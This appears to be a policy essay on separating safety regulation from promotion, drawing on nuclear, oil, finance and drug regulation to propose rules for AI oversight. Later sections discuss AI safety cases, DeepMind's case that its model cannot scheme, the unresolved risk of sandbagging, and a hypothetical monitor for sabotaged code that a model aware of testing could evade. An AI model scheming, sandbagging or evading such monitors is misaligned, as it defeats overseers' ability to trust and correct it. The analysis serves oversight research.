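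This arrangement largely addresses the 1957 worry about staff. A private body can pay more than the government, hire people who know the business and grow with the industry without waiting for Congress to fund it. Industry money alone does not make a regulator private, since the NRC also recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. FINRA differs mainly in that its members helped create it and still elect part of its board.

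FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows how the model can fail. It too had a dual mandate, because it owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Quoting in even eighths kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which cost investors money. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers. The association moved regulation into a separate subsidiary and later sold Nasdaq.

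Separation from the stock market did not prevent other failures. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that its staff, despite earlier warnings, had missed opportunities to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors about $7 billion. The SEC had missed the same fraud and had failed to stop Bernard Madoff after several detailed tips, so these cases are poor evidence that a public regulator would have done better.

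A private regulator with public powers also faces legal limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. The public supervisor therefore needs enough experts to review the hardest cases itself, even if the government chose this model because it lacked them. Several people have proposed a version of FINRA for AI, which would face the same difficulty.

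### When separation is worth the lost coordination

Carrigan's main argument for combining functions is that conflicting goals can depend on the same work. An official who leases the seabed studies the geology of an area, and so does an engineer who judges whether a well there is safe. If they work for different bodies, one may not learn what the other knows. Carrigan adds that separating staff within an agency can cause the same problem, as it did with the old offshore service's revenue staff and engineers.

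A simple calculation shows how much coordination a government can afford to lose. Suppose the safety staff detect a fraction *d* of serious dangers, and the agency acts on a fraction *a* of those. It then deals with *d* × *a* of them. Separation may lower *d*, because staff hear less, and raise *a*, because nobody is protecting the industry. It improves safety when

*d*₂/*d*₁ > *a*₁/*a*₂,

where 1 stands for the combined agency and 2 for the separate one. For example, a combined agency that detects 90 per cent of dangers and acts on 60 per cent of those deals with 54 per cent overall. If a separate agency would act on 80 per cent, it comes out ahead as long as it still detects more than 67.5 per cent. It could lose up to a quarter of its ability to detect dangers and still be the better choice.

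These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any agency. But the formula helps identify which problem a government has. In 1971 the AEC knew about the failed cooling tests in Idaho, but it rushed out interim rules to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays instead of taking time to study the problem. Its promotional aims affected its response to a known danger, so separation was a sensible remedy. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had failed to connect reports from different plants, and separating it further from the promoters would not have helped.

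A good reply to Carrigan is that separate bodies can share information if the law makes them. Congress can require a leasing bureau to send its surveys to the safety regulator, and can give the regulator its own right to inspect companies' records. It is harder to write a law that makes a manager give equal weight to two goals. Separate bodies also usually have to put their disagreements in writing, and someone above them has to settle the matter, whereas a manager inside a single agency can settle it in a conversation that leaves no record. Carrigan's own statistics show that regulators with other jobs tend to perform worse, though they don't show that splitting those agencies would help.

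The reply assumes that a government has enough skilled people to staff two bodies and enough political stability to keep them separate. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller tested that assumption for oil in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011). Norway had given commercial work to a state oil company, policy to a ministry and technical oversight to a separate directorate. Development agencies had considered recommending this design elsewhere, so the researchers compared ten oil-producing countries that had organised the work differently.

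The researchers concluded that a country could develop its oil industry successfully without separating the functions. Separation had worked where the government had both capable institutions and real political competition. Competition helps because a party that may soon lose power has reason to want an overseer its rivals can't control. Where skilled staff were scarce, they thought a country might do better to combine the functions until it had trained more people. Angola, for instance, left much of the regulation to its state oil company and still attracted foreign companies and raised production. The hardest cases were countries with strong political competition but weak institutions, because no single body could control the industry and there were too few skilled people to run several.

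The study measured how well countries developed their oil, not worker deaths or oil spills, and a country can raise production while neglecting safety. Ten countries are also too few to separate the effect of organisation from that of history or luck. In 2004 Norway went further and moved responsibility for safety from the directorate, which also managed the country's oil resources, to a new authority.

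The United States and Britain have the general conditions in which the Norwegian design worked, but they are short of public officials who understand frontier AI. That puts them closer to the AEC's position in 1957 than to Norway's. David Toll expected then that the case for a combined agency would weaken with time, but nobody set a date for reviewing the arrangement. A government that starts with separate promotion and safety staffs inside one agency because experts are scarce could set a legal deadline for reconsidering that choice, and require the safety staff to publish their findings in the meantime.

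AI also differs from nuclear power in having uses throughout the economy, as many critics of the comparison point out, and this affects where a regulator should go. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Japan could move its nuclear regulator from the economy ministry to the environment ministry, which had little interest in building reactors. With AI, the health department may want it for hospitals and the defence department for weapons, so a government may struggle to find a neutral department. That makes an independent commission more attractive for AI than it was for food or oil, provided the law protects its members from dismissal and gives them their own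 budget for tests.

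## Writing rules that protect evidence and dissent

Even an independent commission with its own budget depends on others for evidence. Japan's new nuclear authority no longer answers to the ministry that promotes reactors, yet it learned about the doubtful earthquake data at Hamaoka from a whistleblower. Whatever structure a government chooses, it needs rules about who may see evidence, who must publish it and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The table lists seven such rules in the order a drafter would need them, each with a failure it might have prevented.

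| Rule | What a law could require | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | The regulator may copy records and run its own tests without the owner's consent | Japan's regulator first saw TEPCO's high tsunami estimates four days before the disaster |
| Published advice | Experts' reports and signed dissents come out when the decision-maker receives them | The FAA's estimate of 15 more 737 MAX crashes stayed private for a year |
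| A written answer | A named official accepts or rejects each recommendation, with reasons, by a deadline | The AEC's commissioners overrode doubts about the Detroit reactor in a private meeting |
| A separate investigator | Someone who did not approve the activity finds out what went wrong | An AEC official wrote the report that cleared the AEC's tests of killing sheep |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff may go straight to the regulator, which keeps their names secret | Japanese officials gave TEPCO the name of an inspector who had reported hidden damage |
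| Secure money and terms | Safety research has its own budget, and nobody may dismiss its overseers without cause | The AEC moved money from ordinary reactor safety to the breeder |
| A stated default | The law sets out what must stop, and when, if the evidence settles nothing | TEPCO's reactors kept running while it waited for a study |

### Access to evidence and published advice

Access comes first because the other rules are of little use if the company withholds the evidence. In Britain, developers give access to AI models voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute will see a model before release. The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

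Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this is still not enough, because developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose these decisions. If a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck, a developer who tries five versions of the test has an 83 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵), and could truthfully report it. A right of access should therefore cover failed and abandoned tests as well as the ones a developer reports.

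Agencies usually resist publishing unwelcome advice, so reformers need something to trade. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered Congress's Joint Committee the experts' report on the Detroit breeder reactor only if members kept it "administratively confidential". The members refused. The AEC wanted an insurance bill, and Senator Anderson later used it to secure public reports and hearings.

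Anderson was in a strong position because reactor owners could not get enough insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, which Walker and Wellock record was far more than any other American industry could get, but it seemed too little for a serious accident. General Electric warned that it would stop work on the Dresden power station without government coverage. Consolidated Edison said it would finish its Indian Point plant near New York but would not load the fuel. In August 1957, Congress passed the bill, which added $500 million of government coverage and included Anderson's reforms. AI developers who want limits on their liability could similarly have to accept reforms in return.

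The reforms had gaps. The panel had to publish its reports on licence applications but not its general advice. In 1966 it drafted a letter about the danger of melting cores in large reactors, but the commissioners persuaded it to accept a task force instead of sending it. The commissioners also did not have to reply to the panel's objections. Congress had weakened the hearing requirement in 1962, so that a hearing before a plant began operating was compulsory only if somebody asked for one.

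Publication can make experts more guarded, which was a fair argument for keeping some advice private. Signed dissents reduce this problem because a committee then has less need for vague wording that everyone can accept. Signed dissents would also have made it harder for the AEC to present the veterinarians in the Utah sheep case as unanimous.

### An investigator with no rules to defend

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot write safety rules, license anyone or impose fines. Congress removed the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, having decided that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. Investigators often have to ask whether the regulator made a mistake, which would be awkward for the regulator's own staff to do.

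Britain had no such body for offshore oil when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988. Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, shows that the first investigation went to J. R. Petrie, the energy department's own director of safety. His investigation identified possible failings in the operator's system for authorising maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the later public inquiry, also examined the department's inspectors. He found that they were "inadequately trained, guided and led", as quoted by an opposition MP in Hansard (1990).

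The American board can only recommend changes, but the law requires the Transportation Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends to the department. The reply is available to the public and must give reasons for refusing any part of the recommendation.

The FAA must answer the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations, but it does not have to accept them. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, the board recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers for holds of that type. The FAA eventually declined because it thought the benefits would not justify the cost. In May 1996, a fire in a similar hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The board named the FAA's failure to require the equipment among the causes, and the FAA required it in 1998. The letters between the board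 and the FAA had not prevented the accident, but they clearly recorded who had decided what, and why.

The board also depends on the companies it investigates. It invites manufacturers and airlines to supply technical experts, who know the aircraft best but have an interest in the outcome. The board does the final analysis without them, which limits their influence but doesn't eliminate it.

AI developers still mostly investigate their own incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on worrying behaviour it had seen in its models over the previous six months. This was more than the law required, but OpenAI chose which events to report. One proposal in Hatz's review is that developers decide in advance which types of event they must report, so that nobody decides after seeing how embarrassing an incident is. A separate investigator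 of AI incidents would also need developers to preserve their logs, as airlines preserve flight recorders.

### Whistleblowers, budgets and terms of office

In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi, told Japanese officials that TEPCO had hidden damage to a reactor. The officials gave his name to TEPCO and asked the company to inspect its own plant. The public did not learn that TEPCO had falsified inspection records until 2002. Rules that promise to keep a whistleblower's name secret therefore need a penalty for officials who reveal it.

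Whistleblowers also need protection in case their employer identifies them. Under American law, once a nuclear worker shows that a safety report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them regardless. The British committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. Laws that cover only reports of lawbreaking are a particular problem in AI, because a developer can do something dangerous that no law yet forbids.

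Secure funding and fixed terms help protect the people who receive these reports. A law can give safety research its own budget and require an agency to notify the legislature before moving any of that money. A fixed term makes it safer for an official to disagree with a president, but it doesn't change the official's legal duties. Walker notes that the AEC's commissioners served five-year terms, and they still put reactor development first.

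### Piper Alpha and the safety case

The last rule, a stated default, works best when somebody has to make a complete argument that a reviewer can accept or reject. Engineers call this a safety case, a structured argument in which the operator uses evidence to show that an activity is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread to offshore oil because of the Piper Alpha disaster.

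On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the operator, Occidental, had been too easily satisfied that its safety arrangements were working. He recommended moving offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated workplace safety on land.

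Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against dual mandates than the move suggests. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament that Cullen had found "no evidence that the Department put production before safety". Wakeham was defending his own department, but a shortage of inspectors explains much of what Cullen criticised. The opposition said the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations and that nine of its 46 safety posts were vacant. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, but admitted the department was struggling to recruit.

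Under the rules that followed, the operator of each installation has to build its case in steps:

1. Describe the installation, its equipment and the work that people do there.
2. List the ways a major accident could happen, such as a gas leak, a blowout or a collision with a ship.
3. Estimate how likely each accident is and how many people it could kill.
4. Show that the precautions reduce the risk to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". An operator may leave out a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit, which is stricter than the *C*/*H* threshold.
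5. Show that people on board would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape.
6. Explain how managers will keep all of this working, and how they will check that staff follow the system.

The Health and Safety Executive judges the case, and its assessors send the operator written notes about any problems. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that the operator had to solve before they could accept the case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Since 30 November 1995 it has been illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case.

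The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, published early evidence of the rules' effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). According to estimates from the operators' own safety cases, planned improvements on 13 installations would cut expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of that fall, and the other ten together accounted for about half a death a year. The regulator thought the rules were probably only one of several causes of the improvements, since companies had started making changes straight after the disaster.

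Surveys by Aberdeen University offer some evidence that the rules mattered. Nine of 21 companies said the rules had directly influenced how they managed safety. Among workers, 72 per cent felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted safety case. But more than one in five wrongly thought the regulator wrote the safety cases. Many of the people the documents were meant to protect therefore had little to do with them. The rules had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

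Many managers complained that the process was too bureaucratic. One company had to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. Many hired outside contractors to calculate the risks, which met the requirement, but their own staff learned less about the dangers.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case was only about a year old, but it had been a paper exercise. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. They had looked for evidence to confirm this and missed the fire hazard. Safety cases are especially prone to this error because the people who write them want a particular answer.

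Moving offshore safety to a new regulator did not end the industry's influence either. Woolfson claimed in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that companies had effectively vetoed one set of rules after another in negotiations. Thirty years after the disaster, the Press and Journal reported a warning from the Health and Safety Executive that some operators had recently come "perilously close to disaster". Britain has had no platform fire on the same scale since 1988, but such accidents are too rare for this to prove much.

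### How AI developers have used safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates for them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further and said that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is a fair description of their status in the field.

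Anthropic has come closest to publishing dissent. It lets METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read unredacted drafts of some of its risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. When Anthropic changed a later report during the review, METR (2026) published its opinion of both versions and explained the differences. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the harm that could follow if AI greatly sped up AI research before it could do all of that research by itself.

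The AEC's panel could not publish a disagreement like that in 1956. But METR reviews what Anthropic chooses to show it and cannot stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not.

Safety engineers have a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers write their safety cases after building a model, when the main question left is whether tests have found anything wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines, but they also have to show that they made careful decisions throughout the design. A safety case begun after the model is built can easily become what engineers call "paper safety".

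One answer is to require a case earlier, when it is easier to refuse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI agent to write code. The case is an argument that the company could later show the agent is safe if it built certain controls and collected certain evidence. A manager uses it to decide whether to pay for that work. The case also lists "defeaters", doubts that would undo a claim if they proved correct.

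Nobody has yet shown that AI safety cases reduce harm. They lack even rough before-and-after estimates like those for the 13 oil installations, partly because engineers know much more about how gas burns than anyone knows about why a model behaves as it does.

### DeepMind's case on scheming

Google DeepMind published one of the clearest AI safety cases in 2025. It claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

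- To cause severe harm this way, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans, and it would also need to understand its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested the premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly, but found neither premise well supported.

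The reviewers challenged the first claim with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers. Nobody had hidden anything, so severe harm does not always require great skill at hiding. DeepMind could reply that this was an accident, but staff who miss an honest mistake could also miss a deliberate error that looks the same. The reviewers' other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because they had defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion.

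On the second premise, they found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse than it could.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research. They published their review about a year after the model first came out. A regulator could not run a licensing system that way, because it has to be able to refuse a license before the activity begins.

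### A narrower claim, with a default

A smaller claim is easier to check. Suppose a developer wants to let a model change the software on its live systems and gives an outside reviewer this case. The figures are hypothetical.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next three months, the model will not get a sabotaged change into the live systems |
| Argument | A monitoring program and a human engineer check every change first |
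| Evidence | Testers told the model to hide a flaw in each of 300 changes, and the checkers caught all 300 |
| Weakest step | The model tried as hard in the tests as it would in a real attempt, and the checkers are as alert on an ordinary day |
| Default if the reviewer is not convinced | The model may work on copies of the systems but may not change the live ones |

By the rule of three, the evidence only rules out a miss rate above 1 per cent. If the model made 2,000 changes a week and sabotaged one in 100, it would make 20 sabotage attempts a week. With a 1 per cent miss rate, one would succeed about every five weeks. The evidence is therefore too weak to support a claim about three months, even if the testers did everything right. The developer would need about 15,600 tests without a miss to bring the expected number of successful attempts over three months below 0.05.

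More tests of the same kind would not fix the weakest step. If the model can recognise a test and hold back, 15,600 clean results may be no better evidence than 300. The developer would need different evidence, such as tests the model could not distinguish from real work, or flaws that engineers secretly plant during an ordinary week to check whether their colleagues are paying attention.

The default provides much of the protection, because the model can still work on copies after a refusal. A refusal therefore slows the developer down without ending the project, and the reviewer is under less pressure to agree than the AEC was once a company had built a reactor. The case should also lapse if the developer gives the model new tools or replaces it with a more capable one.

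The law would also have to give the reviewer a deadline, or the default could become an indefinite ban that nobody had to justify. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for DeepMind's much broader claim. Six people working full time could have put in the same hours in about three weeks, so a limit of one or two months seems realistic for a claim this narrow.

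## Guarding against excessive caution

A reviewer who can refuse a dangerous project can also refuse or delay a good one. Many critics expect regulators whose only duty is safety to do this routinely, because the public blames them for visible accidents but rarely for benefits that didn't arrive. For example, reporters can interview the families of 100 people killed by a drug that officials approved, but nobody can identify the 1,000 patients whom a delayed drug would have saved.

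A pure safety mandate therefore gives officials a reason to play down the cost of preventing harm. If they feel all of the blame for an accident but only a tenth of the cost of delay, they will act at a tenth of the *C*/*H* threshold, for example when the probability of harm is 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. They will demand more proof of safety than the public would want if it could see both kinds of loss.

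### Delayed medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example. In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence about the sedative thalidomide, which was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy gave her a well-deserved award, but few reviewers, if any, seem to have become famous for approving a good drug on time.

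Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The FDA could already refuse unsafe drugs, so the new requirement had little to do with thalidomide's harms. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, quotes two drug researchers who believed that thalidomide would also have passed under the new law.

According to the Becker Friedman Institute, in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared what consumers gained from the requirement by not buying ineffective drugs with what they lost because some effective ones never reached the market. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on every prescription, according to the blog Healthcare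 Economist.

Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. Beckman, who interviewed executives at eight drug companies, found that new products were already declining before the law and that it had no visible effect on the trend up to 1967. Peltzman's figures partly support this. New combinations of existing ingredients and similar products had dropped from 352 a year in the late 1950s to 239 just before the law, although new compounds had not dropped. The FDA thought that companies were running out of things to discover. Its critics replied that such a shortage should have affected all countries equally, but new drugs had declined much more sharply in the United States than in the rest of the world.

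The critics have the better argument on whether new drugs were lost. By 1976 developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to another Cato Institute essay. General prices had only about doubled, and companies usually make less of something when it becomes so much more expensive. But the size of the loss is very uncertain, because Peltzman had to estimate the value of drugs that nobody had made.

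*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2023) examines two recent cases in which approval became easier. After 2017, when the FDA lowered barriers to generic drugs, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan estimated that this discouraged some innovation, but that consumers gained more than enough to offset the loss. The second case was the accelerated approval of covid vaccines in 2020, which Mulligan says had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccine makers still had to test their products on tens of thousands of volunteers, so this case is better evidence against slow procedures than against requiring proof.

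### Whether regulation stopped nuclear construction

John Graham, who reviewed regulations for President George W. Bush, argued in 2004 that the United States had in effect stopped building reactors after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and had become dependent on fossil fuels as a result. If he was right, caution about reactors did a lot of hidden harm, because air pollution from coal shortens many lives.

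Hansen and Tickner reply in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), that the collapse began well before the accident. In September 1974 utilities had 191 nuclear plants planned or under construction and had delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had forecast.

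This is a good reply to the claim that fear of accidents ended construction, but it doesn't show that regulation was harmless. At 10 per cent interest, a utility that borrows a dollar at the start of a project owes $1.61 after five years and $2.59 after ten. A rule that lengthens construction therefore adds the most to costs when interest rates are high, as they were in the 1970s. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also required changes to half-built plants.

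Licensing is only part of the delay, however. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's timeline shows that the owner of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two new reactors in March 2008, and that the first began commercial operation in July 2023. The NRC granted the licence in February 2012, so licensing took about four of those fifteen years.

### The American turn back towards promotion

Congress and two presidents have accepted much of the critics' case. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, made the NRC rewrite its mission statement. It also helps the NRC recruit and keep staff, which is probably the safest way to speed up a regulator, because more reviewers can finish sooner without checking less.

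President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further. Besides setting the 18-month limit on licensing decisions, it directed the NRC to overhaul its rules and "adopt science-based radiation limits". By late 2026 the NRC had proposed much more than it had finished. In July it published a 553-page proposal, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called possibly its most consequential licensing reform in a generation. Another broad set of changes followed in September (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*).

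Meanwhile the Energy Department, which inherited the promotional role from the 1974 split, began authorising some reactors itself. Trump had set a goal of three new designs reaching criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the third a few days before the deadline, and a fourth soon followed. The department described the fourth as a "zero-power" demonstration. A reactor at zero power produces almost no heat, so the test shows that the chain reaction works but reveals very little about whether the cooling works. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, wrote that the hard part was still to come.

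The NRC's first major reactor rule under the order, finalised in October, lets companies applying for commercial licences use evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports the NRC's assurances that applicants must still meet all its requirements and point out any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant. Ignoring good test data because a promoter paid for it would be wasteful. But the department that decides whether a reactor is safe enough to test also wants it to succeed, so the NRC's reviewers will need to ask which tests the department didn't run.

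The most disputed change concerns radiation. For about 50 years, American nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. In July 2026, the NRC proposed keeping the limits but replacing ALARA with a requirement that facilities take stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limits. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

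The case for ALARA depends on a model called "linear no-threshold", as Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains. It treats the extra risk of cancer as proportional to the dose, however small:

extra risk = *k* × dose.

A common estimate of *k* is 5 per cent per sievert for fatal cancers. US rules allow a nuclear worker 50 millisieverts a year, so a worker who received the full amount for 20 years would accumulate one sievert and have an extra risk of 5 per cent. At 2 millisieverts a year over the same period, the extra risk would be 0.2 per cent. If the model is right, the limits alone permit a substantial risk, and ALARA keeps most workers' risk far lower.

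At low doses, though, scientists struggle to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers, so the model is hard to prove or disprove. The NRC maintains that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, while under the model no dose is entirely free of risk. Supporters of the change also complain that "reasonably achievable" has no fixed end point, so a company designing a new reactor cannot know when it has done enough. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and did not expect much to change at existing plants.

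That complaint would justify a clearer rule, such as one that set how much a company must spend to avoid each unit of dose, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the principle. In late August the NRC was still preparing to abandon ALARA (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

### Britain's growth duty

Since 2017, the Deregulation Act 2015 has required most of Britain's national regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". The government extended the duty to the energy, water and communications regulators in 2024. The duty also covers the Health and Safety Executive, which judges the safety cases for offshore oil.

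This is a weak promotion mandate. A regulator must consider growth but does not have to produce it, and the official guidance says the duty does not justify sacrificing necessary protections. The duty also covers the whole economy, which is safer than a duty to help one industry. In 1988, an official who cared about Britain's long-term growth would have had a good reason to destroy cattle with BSE, because the crisis later closed the export markets that the agriculture minister was trying to protect.

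The weakness, as with drilling leases and inspections, is that growth is easier to measure than safety. If ministers start judging regulators by their contribution to growth, "have regard to" could become a much stronger instruction even if the wording of the law stays the same.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

If regulators are too cautious, there should be many cases in which they acted against a danger that later proved imaginary. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases by searching for terms like "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

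They accepted a case only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", which they defined as at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. The counts below come from their list.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
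| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution had risks of its own | 6 | Limits on nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The conclusion of a review of 88 cases, that false alarms are rare and the fear of them is misplaced, is too strong for its figures. Only 32 of the cases were clearly either real risks or false alarms, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. If half of the unsettled cases proved harmless and met the other condition for a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20.

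Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, the researchers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. The list does contain some surprising entries, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which it classes as a real risk although the FDA regards it as generally safe. But some of the errors understate the risk, such as putting BSE among the unsettled cases even though the human form of the disease had killed well over 100 people.

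In two of the four false alarms, the government did not restrict an industry. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return as badly as the year before. In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The flu epidemic never came. One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this.

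The other two did affect companies. In 1977 the government made manufacturers put a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, but the process that caused them probably doesn't occur in people. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s, although scientists came to agree that such food was safe to eat.

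More fundamentally, a search for famous scares will not find the losses that worried Peltzman. When a company abandons a drug because the trials cost too much, there is no scare and usually no public decision to dispute. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that many people who dismiss a warning as a false alarm are wrong, but it is little help in estimating the losses when regulators approve good things slowly.

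### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are the best recent case in which a technology's promoters were largely right about its safety. Hansen and Tickner listed the crops as an unsettled case in 2013. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

The panel of 20 scientists reviewed animal studies and tests for allergies. Agri-Pulse's *NAS study backs safety of GMO foods* (2016) describes how the panel also compared health data from North America, where people had eaten these foods for two decades, with data from Europe, where they had not. If the foods had caused a common disease, its rate should have risen faster in North America. This is a much better test than a lack of complaints, although it would miss small or very slow effects, which the panel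 acknowledged are hard to detect.

The study had several funders, and the National Academies disclosed that one was the Department of Agriculture, which promotes farming. That is a reason for suspicion, but the panel also contradicted the crops' promoters. It found that the crops had not produced the large yield increases their supporters had promised, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The promoters had been mostly right that the food was safe but had exaggerated the crops' benefits, so a regulator that needs to know how much would be lost by delay should not simply accept the industry's figure.

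### Remedies without a promotion duty

A government can make a regulator take lost benefits seriously without telling it to promote the technology. One way is to have a separate body argue for the benefits. For a new drug, an office representing patients waiting for treatment could send the regulator a written case, and the regulator would have to reply in public, much as the US Transportation Secretary must reply to accident investigators. The danger is that the advocate may also gain the power to decide. The Energy Department, a natural advocate for new reactors, now authorises some of them.

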